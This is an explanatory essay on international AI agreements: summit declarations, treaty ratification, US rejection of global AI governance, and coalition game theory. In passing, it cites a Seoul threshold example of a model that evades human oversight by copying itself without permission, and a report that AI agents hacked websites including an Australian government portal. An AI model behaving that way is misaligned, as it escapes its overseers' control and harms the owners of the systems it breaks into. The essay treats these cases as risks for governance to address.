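# Multilateral AI agreements when a major power rejects global governance

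## What an international AI agreement is and who makes one

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which several governments commit, politically or legally, to a common approach to the technology. Governments have written many since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Most are voluntary. The first AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and had not taken effect by October 2026.

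The usual aim of an international AI agreement is a set of shared safeguards, or measures to prevent harm from AI, such as testing before release, incident reporting or a shutdown mechanism. Negotiators have to plan for the absence of the United States, which hosts most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) reports that the US delegation repeated at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that it "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

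### From a declaration to a treaty with detailed duties

A joint declaration is the lightest form. Governments endorse it in public and take on no legal duties. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992. But a text called a joint declaration can still be a treaty, as the 1984 text on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China is. Its status depends on whether the parties intended to create rights and duties under international law. The verbs are a good first clue to that intent. At Bletchley Park the governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", whereas the standard phrase in a treaty is "each Party shall". A declaration can also become binding over time. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may since have become customary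 law, which binds states because they treat it as binding in practice.

Companies also make promises at these meetings. These are political commitments, since only states and international organisations can be parties to a treaty. Sixteen companies signed a set of voluntary promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories by February 2025. The signatories agreed to assess risks across the life of a system, to define thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. These promises are more exact than most of those governments have made to one another, but several signatories had yet to publish the safety frameworks they had pledged when the Institute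 for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed progress in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. One advantage of company commitments is that a company can sign them whatever its home government thinks of treaties.

A framework convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that consent to it, but it sets general duties and leaves the detail to later instruments. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is the example for AI. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures include testing systems before first use "where appropriate". Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party also reports on its work to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have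 joined.

The convention has wide gaps. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures"; Norway and the European Union chose direct application, and Ukraine chose other measures. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. This last exemption is probably the most important for frontier models, because a model can be dangerous inside the laboratory, before safeguards that begin at release take effect.

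Detailed duties often come in a protocol, a separate treaty that states conclude under the framework. The ozone layer is the textbook case: states agreed on the Vienna Convention in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, with its specific obligations, two years later. An AI protocol on that pattern might require each party to make developers test frontier models for named capabilities before release, and to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. No such treaty exists for AI. A related device is the optional protocol, through which some parties to a treaty accept further duties that the rest do not. It could suit a coalition, meaning the states that go ahead with an agreement whether or not the refusing power joins. (A refusing power is a state whose size or technology matters to the agreement and which declines to take part.)

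### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it, which fixes its form and content. An international organisation usually adopts a text by resolution. A special conference adopts one by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The negotiating states then authenticate the text, after which no state can change it alone.

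States then sign the treaty. When a treaty requires ratification, a state's signature expresses its willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state is not yet bound by the treaty's duties, but once it signs, it must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

A state gives full consent through ratification, the formal act of accepting a treaty's duties. Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, which have the same legal effect, and a state that did not sign can usually join later by accession. Each state files its document with the depositary, defined by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) as the treaty's custodian.

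Even then, the treaty may not bind anyone yet. It starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, either on a date or after a number of ratifications set in its text. The World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol* gives a simple example. That protocol, on abolishing the death penalty, required ten ratifications and a three-month wait. Spain deposited the tenth ratification, and after the wait the protocol became law for the states that had ratified it.

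The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force at least three months after five ratifications, three of which must come from the organisation's member states, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's record *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatures and one ratification by October 2026, that of the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications were still missing. The United States signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, but has not ratified. It cannot block the convention from entering into force, because any five states that meet the membership requirement can bring it into force among themselves.

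The slow pace of ratification is also a problem. Twenty months passed between the treaty's opening for signature and its first ratification. A UN scientific panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which amounts to between nearly three and five doublings in that time. A treaty that names particular models or tests could therefore be out of date before it binds anyone. This is a fair reason to use the framework form, but the treaty still lacks detail.

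### Where governments negotiate

The AI summits are the most visible setting for international AI agreements. A different government hosts each one, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027. The United Nations has the widest membership, and its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

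The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies with like-minded governments, produced the Hiroshima principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Companies now report on their practices under the code through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The G20 also includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies, and the leaders who met in Seoul named it as one of the bodies they wanted to work with on AI governance. States have written a binding AI convention through the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention is open to countries outside Europe, and Canada, Japan and Uruguay have signed it.

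China and the United States have also started their own initiatives. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that by then 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

### Four summits and a widening agenda

Current AI diplomacy starts with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU endorsed. It mainly addresses frontier AI, which the governments define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. The governments feared deliberate misuse and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intent, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.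 They wrote that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". The United States and China both endorsed that language, and no later summit text endorsed by both contains anything like it.

The governments made modest commitments in response. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies suited to them, though national approaches could differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They set no deadline, created no organisation and provided no way to check whether anyone complied. The phrase "existing international fora" occurs four times in the declaration, which suggests the governments had little interest in creating a new body. But they agreed to meet again in 2024, which made the conference the first in a series.

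On the second day, a smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the EU, without China, met ten AI companies to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, added a longer statement there that went into more detail than anyone had at Bletchley Park. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. Their examples were a model that gives meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, contains all the Seoul texts.

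The counts below for the two later summits come from lists published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Summit | Theme | Outcome | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Joint declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders' declaration, ministers' statement, company commitments | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
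| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Joint statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact, access and development | Joint declaration, company commitments | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes |

These counts change because governments can join after the event. New Zealand endorsed the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. Climate Action counted 61 countries that endorsed the Paris statement, and the first official figure for New Delhi was 88 endorsers (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, and the United States did not endorse the Paris statement (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025).

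Between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, the number of endorsers roughly tripled and frontier risk dropped out of the text. Governments seem to have left out the worst dangers partly to gain more endorsers, but the attendees also changed. Bletchley Park was a closed event, while delegates from more than 100 countries came to New Delhi, many of them from states with no frontier developer to regulate.

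Their concerns explain much of why the agenda widened. At Bletchley Park, governments mentioned jobs, climate and the gap between rich and poor countries, but put only frontier risk on their agenda for joint work. In Seoul, ministers listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, encouraged developers to consider their energy use, and welcomed joint efforts to explore how workers could be retrained. By Paris, work and the environment had become separate priorities. Security was one of seven themes in New Delhi, alongside others such as skills, access to computing resources and energy efficiency. Brookings attributes the shift to much of the world wanting to share in AI and fearing exclusion. The consultations before the UN dialogue fit this explanation, since governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

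The agreements described here largely leave out military AI. The Paris statement covers only civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and the Council of Europe's convention does not cover defence.

AI computing power is spread far less evenly across countries than signatures on AI agreements. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Anyone who negotiates or judges an AI agreement therefore has to consider whether states can agree on an agenda that runs from catastrophic misuse to jobs, energy and access for poorer countries, and what an agreement achieves if the state that hosts most frontier developers stays out.

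## What the United States refuses and what it still signs

US officials have described what they refuse in several ways since February 2025. Some statements rule out only control by an international body, while others seem to rule out almost any shared rule. These differences matter to anyone drafting an agreement.

### The statements from Paris to Shenzhen

Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. R Street, a think tank that welcomed the speech, quotes him at length in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, but he still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He was firmest about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, which he said America "cannot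 and will not accept". According to Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025), his main target was the European Union.

The standard US formula dates from September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The UN's automatic transcript has "control in global governance", which would leave room for global governance without central control, but US diplomats used "and" a month later in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). There they called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said the United States was ready "to engage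 with countries to foster innovation". This version therefore rejects giving international bodies authority over AI but leaves room for cooperation between governments.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios had shortened his wording to a total rejection of "global governance of AI". In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg proposed an alternative he called "innovation sovereignty", in which trusted partners would specialise and build new technology together, and no country would try to recreate the whole supply chain at home. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that, at the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau objected by name to the United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

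President Trump made the two most recent major statements himself. On 22 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his administration's name for AI). But Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he also said AI has "some bad elements" that governments must manage very carefully.

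The US refusal of global AI governance has become broader and vaguer. "Globalist" has no legal meaning, so the written statement of October 2025 is probably the better guide for anyone drafting an agreement, although the president's words carry more authority.

### The US argument and the replies to it

Kratsios (2026) makes the fullest version of the argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He starts by claiming that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and he prefers rules for each sector and use. The case for local governance is persuasive for most uses of AI. Good rules for AI in a hospital, for example, depend on the country's health system, language and law.

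The claim that governance should be local is much weaker for harm that crosses borders. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia cannot prevent that by regulating Australian developers. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Vance's complaint about Europe, because European rules for AI sold in Europe are local governance.

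Kratsios's second argument is that bureaucracy and central control slow adoption. He fears that AI will go the way of nuclear power, which he describes as a foundation for abundance that countries left unused for decades. But nuclear power also lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which is a reason to have safeguards. Kratsios names lack of trust and lack of regulatory certainty as the two main limits on adoption in the United States, and he concedes that regulatory and other frameworks are "necessary to earn the public's trust". A company that sells in fifty countries would get more certainty from one shared test than from fifty different ones. Kratsios could answer that a bad international standard is harder to repeal than a bad national one. That is true, and negotiators can address it by putting a review date in the text.

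He also argues that a focus on "speculative risks" protects incumbents and isolates developing countries. As in other industries, compliance has fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up in a poor country may not be able to. This matters less if the rules apply only to frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to train one. Kratsios says the four largest US AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and the cost of safety testing is a small barrier to entry compared with that.

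The two extra barriers to adoption that he lists for developing countries are finance and a shortage of technical skill, not regulation. Some of these countries' governments have asked for the rules that he says would hurt them. At the Security Council in September 2025, Panama's foreign minister called an international regulatory framework an urgent need, and Sierra Leone's wanted a global framework to limit the power that "a few countries and private companies" hold over everyone else.

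Kratsios has a stronger case when he dismisses many international efforts as "purely symbolic". The Bletchley Declaration largely fits that description. But this is a reason to make commitments more exact, and his own government endorsed a voluntary declaration at the summit where he made the criticism. He calls the alternative to symbolism "a sacrifice of national self-determination", but the United States is free to refuse any treaty, and it relies on treaties for other dangerous technologies. In their October 2025 statement, US diplomats called compliance with arms control and nonproliferation agreements "essential for international peace, security, and stability", and asked all states to hold violators accountable.

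The last argument is that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucracy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny easier. The concern about tyranny is serious, because an international body that decided who could train powerful models would hold enormous power, and authoritarian governments would have a say in it. But a duty to test models or report incidents gives nobody that control. Power can also become concentrated without any agreement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council of that risk, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

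Negotiators could leave out climate and equity to address the US complaint, but this may help less than they hope. In September 2025, Kratsios put "so-called existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, on the same list of ideological fixations. A year later, Trump compared warnings about AI safety with warnings about climate change, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). A text about catastrophic risk alone could therefore meet the same hostility. But the United States seems to accept equity when it is described in other terms. Kratsios said in New Delhi that developing countries were falling behind, and announced finance and technical volunteers to help them adopt US technology.

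That offer is part of an export policy that explains some of the refusal. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a US executive order on AI exports aims at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. The administration thus doesn't object to much of the world sharing standards if they are American and spread through trade. This doesn't make Kratsios's arguments wrong, but US officials will probably judge any text partly by its effect on sales.

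Some leading US developers disagree with the government. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected.

### Five possible objections

"Global governance" could stand for at least five different things that the United States dislikes. Each would call for a different change to a draft:

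- The forum. If the problem is the UN, the coalition can negotiate somewhere else.
- Legal force. If the problem is binding duties, the coalition can write a voluntary text.
- The subjects covered. If the problem is climate, equity or catastrophic risk, negotiators can drop the subject or put it in a separate text.
- Outside inspection. If the problem is foreign inspectors in US laboratories, each country can test its own developers and share the results.
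- Foreign rules for US companies. If this is the problem, changes to the international text may not help, because the rules can come from national law.

The texts the United States accepted and those it declined offer a partial test. The table adds two sources to those already named. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the UN vote. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the United States had not signed the Paris Call, a voluntary text on AI safety and security.

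| Text | Form | Main subject | US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Treaty | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Signed in 2024, not ratified by October 2026 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Voluntary | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary | Access and development | Endorsed |
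| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | US-led declaration | Regulation that favours innovation | Launched it; more than 20 countries support it |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary | Safety and security | Did not sign |
| Draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, November 2026 | Non-binding | The UN's role in AI for development | Voted against |

The United States also leads Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative, which fits its preference for agreements among chosen partners.

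Whether an agreement is legally binding does not by itself explain which ones the United States supports. The Paris statement, the Paris Call and the UN draft created no binding duties, and the United States declined all three. An agreement may still need to be voluntary to win US support, but that was clearly not enough. Brookings suggests that the New Delhi endorsement might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, which is a reasonable reading but rests on a single text. The United States launched the other declaration it backed in this period, so its support for that one reflects its own aims and doesn't show what it will accept from others. The Council of Europe convention doesn't settle the matter either, since the other signatories have also been slow to ratify it.

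The evidence of an objection to the forum is more direct, because Kratsios and Landau both criticised UN processes by name. But the forum cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement and the Paris Call both came from outside the UN. The United States also does not avoid every international organisation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes a new fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI.

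The UN vote is weaker evidence than it first appears. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so many countries besides the United States also declined to support it. Russia had introduced the text. The European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions there, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

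In the same committee, the United States was one of only three countries to vote against a draft on trade, saying that such discussions belonged in other forums, including the World Trade Organization. It also refused to support a draft on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. A US vote against an AI resolution may therefore have more to do with the General Assembly, or with the states behind the text, than with AI.

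The subjects covered fit the pattern better. The United States backed texts about adoption and opportunity and declined texts about sustainability, safety and the role of the UN. But the themes in New Delhi included energy efficiency and access to computing resources, which are closely related to climate and equity. US officials seem able to accept such subjects when the text presents them as ways to spread AI.

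The change between Paris and New Delhi has at least two rival explanations. One is timing, since the Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump returned to office, when his administration was still reversing its predecessor's AI policy. The other is the host. Vance used his visit to Paris to attack European regulation, while Kratsios went to New Delhi to promote US exports. With so few texts, nobody can separate the effects of timing and host from the effect of the texts' subjects.

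The US objection to outside inspection has hardly been tested. None of the texts that the United States endorsed or launched would send foreign inspectors into a US laboratory. Among the texts it declined, the Paris Call comes closest, with a promise of outside testing "where appropriate". An international inspectorate would presumably count as "centralized control". Shared testing methods may not, because Brookings notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, still convenes an international network of similar institutes. A coalition that wants US participation in safety work should probably begin with that network.

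The evidence for the fifth objection, to foreign rules for US companies, comes from Vance's speech, not the table. This objection is also the hardest for a coalition to avoid. Suppose ten governments each required safety tests for any frontier model sold in their own market. They could do this without a UN body, a treaty or foreign inspectors, and without addressing climate, but they would still be doing what Vance said America would not accept.

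The pattern best supports the view that the United States objects to certain subjects and, less clearly, to UN forums. It is consistent with a dislike of binding duties but doesn't prove one. A negotiator could test this further by proposing a short voluntary text, drafted outside the UN, on a single harm that crosses borders, such as AI agents that break into government websites. If the United States declined even that, the coalition would know that the main obstacle wasn't the UN, legal force, or climate and equity.

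### How far the refusal depends on one administration

Every statement above comes from Trump, his vice president or officials who serve under them. The Biden administration took a very different position. It endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, signed the Council of Europe's convention and launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. The Greek prime minister praised the military declaration at the Security Council in September 2025, a few speakers before Kratsios. In December 2024, the United States made an AI briefing the signature event of its month as president of the Security Council, according to the United Nations page for the meeting. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes the change of tone by September 2025.

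R Street notes that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week. A later president could return to the summits just as quickly, because endorsing a voluntary declaration requires no new law. The present administration has also shown some flexibility, endorsing the declaration in New Delhi only a year after refusing to endorse the one in Paris.

However, a coalition waiting for a new president would have to wait until January 2029. At the UN panel's estimated rate, the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle would double three to six more times by then.

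A new president might not join a binding agreement either. Under Biden, the United States supported safety language and cooperation on testing, but the declarations it endorsed gave no international body authority over US developers. Biden's government also planned to restrict AI exports through a framework that, according to Kratsios, put partners such as India in a second tier. A return to that policy would probably restore US support for voluntary safety commitments, but it would not guarantee that the United States would ratify a treaty or give other coalition members equal access to its technology.

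## Working out whether the agreement needs the refusing power

A coalition that expects the United States to stay out needs to check whether the willing states gain enough from the agreement to keep to it, and whether their safeguards cover enough of the danger to be worth the burden. An agreement can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Theorists of international cooperation have mostly studied the first, in cases of trade, money and pollution. The second depends on where AI development takes place.

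### The argument that cooperation needs a dominant state

The most discouraging theory for such a coalition comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so deep because no country stabilised the world economy. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to other countries' goods, continued to lend when private lenders stopped, and supplied cash in a banking crisis. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to, and the United States was unwilling to do it even though it had the money. Each country then tried to protect itself, which left all of them worse off.

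Political scientists turned this into hegemonic stability theory, in which a hegemon is a state far more powerful than the rest. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes the theory as the view that strong international regimes, or sets of shared rules, develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, called it American political scientists' most prominent approach to economic relations between the advanced capitalist countries.

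The theory treats a stable world economy as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Each state would rather leave the others to provide it, so no state does unless it is so large that it would gain more from stability than it would spend providing it alone. That state then provides it, and the rest benefit without contributing.

For AI, the theory predicts that shared safeguards will fail without the United States, whose position resembles the one Kindleberger described, of a country that could lead but chose not to. But the comparison is flawed because Kindleberger's stabiliser had to spend its own money on other countries' problems, while most AI safeguards would only require the United States to regulate its own companies and would also protect Americans.

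Robert Keohane made the best-known case against the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984). The United States had led the creation of the trade and monetary institutions after the Second World War, and states continued to cooperate through them in the 1970s, when American dominance was fading. Keohane argued that they did so because the institutions were useful to them, making new deals easier to negotiate and helping each state see whether the others kept their promises. States that expect to deal with each other again can also respond to a broken promise the next time they negotiate. Because institutions are hard to build, governments prefer to keep an imperfect one.

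Keohane's argument is only partly encouraging for an AI coalition, because the institutions he studied already existed when American power declined. AI diplomacy has few existing institutions, mainly the network of national testing institutes and the OECD's reporting system for companies. The coalition would have to build most of the others without a dominant state, and Keohane's argument gives less support for building institutions than for maintaining them.

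*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separated a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon provides the shared benefit alone, from a coercive version, in which it makes smaller states contribute. Both versions assume that states cannot organise collective action. Snidal dropped that assumption and showed with simple formal models that a hegemon's decline could leave the whole group better off and spread the gains more fairly. The intuition is that medium-sized states have no reason to contribute while the hegemon provides everything, but once it stops, they know they will lose the benefit unless they act. *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (Hovi and Rasch, 1986) called Snidal's argument ill-founded but reached the same conclusion with a different model.

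Other critics doubted that the good was public. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa lists this assumption among three that critics had challenged. Their objection matters for AI because a coalition can limit some benefits, such as shared test results, to its members.

The critics have the stronger argument, but they were writing about a hegemon in decline. The United States has rejected global AI governance without being in decline, since it has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI systems. The medium-sized states Snidal described may still decide to act, but their agreement would not cover the largest source of the danger.

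### The smallest coalition that holds

In a 1973 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling used k for the smallest number of participants who can gain by cooperating while everyone else carries on as before. The debate about hegemons then becomes a question of how many states are needed. If one state would gain on balance by acting alone, k is 1 and that state will do so. If k is 4, any four willing states can gain by cooperating, and none of them has to be dominant.

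The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that states don't have to join a treaty and that no third party can effectively make them comply. The agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the simplest version of Barrett's model, all states are alike and each decides whether to apply a safeguard, such as compulsory testing before release. A state that applies it bears a cost, c, and gives every state, including itself, a benefit, b. Because b is less than c, no state would apply it alone. If m states apply the safeguard, each outsider gets mb and each member gets mb − c.

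The members decide together, and they apply the safeguard only if it brings them at least as much as it costs them, which means mb must be at least c. The smallest whole number m that satisfies this is Schelling's k, and it is the only size at which the coalition is stable.

Suppose there are ten states, c is 10 and b is 3. Three members would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they would not act. Four members would each gain 12 and lose 10, so k is 4.

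| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | What a member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12, because the other four continue |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 27, because the other nine continue |

A fifth member would net 5 inside the coalition. If it left, the other four would still cover their costs, so they would continue and the fifth would get 12. It would lose the benefit of its own safeguard, worth 3, but save the cost of 10, leaving it 7 better off. The same is true of every member in a coalition larger than four. A coalition of four is different because each member knows that the agreement would collapse without it.

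The four members achieve much less than ten would. All ten states together gain 80, compared with 200 under full cooperation.

This is partly encouraging for a negotiator, because the agreement can survive a single refusal and holds even if six of the ten states refuse. But each refusing state gets 12 while each member nets 2, so a government could fully accept the coalition's account of the danger and still prefer to stay out. It might even gain by refusing early and publicly, because the others would then know that they had to supply the four members themselves.

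The model also implies that more important safeguards have smaller stable coalitions. If b rises from 3 to 6, two states are enough to break even, so the stable coalition shrinks to two and achieves only a fifth of the possible gain. If b falls to 1.2, nine states have to join. They achieve nine tenths of the possible gain, but even full cooperation would then bring each state only 2. A large membership can therefore mean that the agreement requires little of its members or brings them little benefit.

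Barrett's fuller models lead to the same conclusion. A chapter from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes one in which ten states choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. Three states sign and earn 4,600 each, while each outsider earns 6,200. A fourth state would earn only 5,600 by signing, so it stays out. The agreement raises the ten states' total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the agreement achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. In this version, the limit stays at three however many states share the problem. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes more generally that such agreements achieve little when many states share a resource.

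Osmani and Tol object that this kind of model cannot explain treaties with very high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They are right, so negotiators should probably look closely at what the simple version of the model assumes.

### The assumptions behind the small number

The first assumption is that all states are alike, which is plainly false for AI. Suppose one of the ten hosts many more frontier developers, so its safeguard is worth 8 to each state instead of 3. Applying a safeguard still costs 10, and the members of a coalition either all apply their safeguards or all drop them. Two kinds of coalition are then stable: the large state with any one other, since their safeguards are together worth 11, and any four of the smaller states. The FAO chapter warns that the model can have more than one stable outcome when states differ.

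The large state is useful in this example but not essential. It would become essential if the smaller states' safeguards were worth only 1 each. All nine would then give each state a benefit of 9 at a cost of 10, so no coalition could form without the large state. A negotiator can apply the same test to a real draft by adding up what the willing states' safeguards would be worth to each of them and comparing the total with that state's cost.

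The model also assumes that states decide only once. Real governments meet every year, and members can threaten to drop their own safeguards if others leave. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a repeated version, in which a threat counts only if members would still want to carry it out when the time came. Repetition improves cooperation little when many states share the problem, because punishment also hurts the states that impose it. A government that suspended its safety tests to punish a defector would put its own citizens at risk. In his later article, Barrett is more hopeful about small groups whose members deal with one another often. This may favour agreements on frontier AI, since only a few states host the developers that matter most.

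The simple version also assumes that every state can see who applies the safeguard. Suppose one of the four members secretly stops applying it. The cheat now gets 9 instead of 2, while the other three continue, unaware that they are each losing 1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises this possibility for AI: a government could sign an agreement and continue development through classified programmes or private companies. Even a small coalition therefore needs a way to check what its members do.

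Finally, the model contains no penalties or rewards. An outsider gives up 7 by joining, so a members-only benefit or a penalty for staying out would make all ten states join if it were worth more than 7. This is the reasoning behind clubs and trade penalties. But Barrett finds that simple payments between states, by themselves, have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain.

### How the efforts of different states combine

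Many AI measures differ from the cases so far, in which each state's safeguard added the same amount to everyone's protection. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) notes that the difficulty of collective action on AI depends on whether one actor or several combined determine the outcome. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983).

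In the ordinary case, efforts add up, as when several countries cut their pollution. In the second case, the weakest effort determines the outcome. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each citizen builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In the third case, the best effort does. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, the city is safe as long as one hits it.

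Sharing incident reports is close to the ordinary case. Each report adds to what everyone knows about how AI systems fail, although the hundredth report of the same fault adds less than the first. A coalition can do this without the United States, and it would lose less than the US share of AI development suggests, because incidents happen where people use AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the number of people who use conversational AI each week at over a billion. A government can collect reports about American models from its own hospitals, banks and police, but it would miss failures inside US laboratories, which may be the earliest warnings.

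Containing dangerous models depends on the state that makes the weakest effort. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run it. The UN panel says the developer can then do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. If nine states keep such models secure and a tenth allows a release, all ten are exposed.

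Needing every state to take part also changes the incentives. Suppose that containment works only if all ten states join, and that it is worth 20 to each state and costs each 10. A state that drops out saves 10 but loses 20, so no state wants to free-ride. But if one state refuses, the other nine bear the cost and get no protection, so it makes sense for them to go ahead only if they are confident that the tenth will join.

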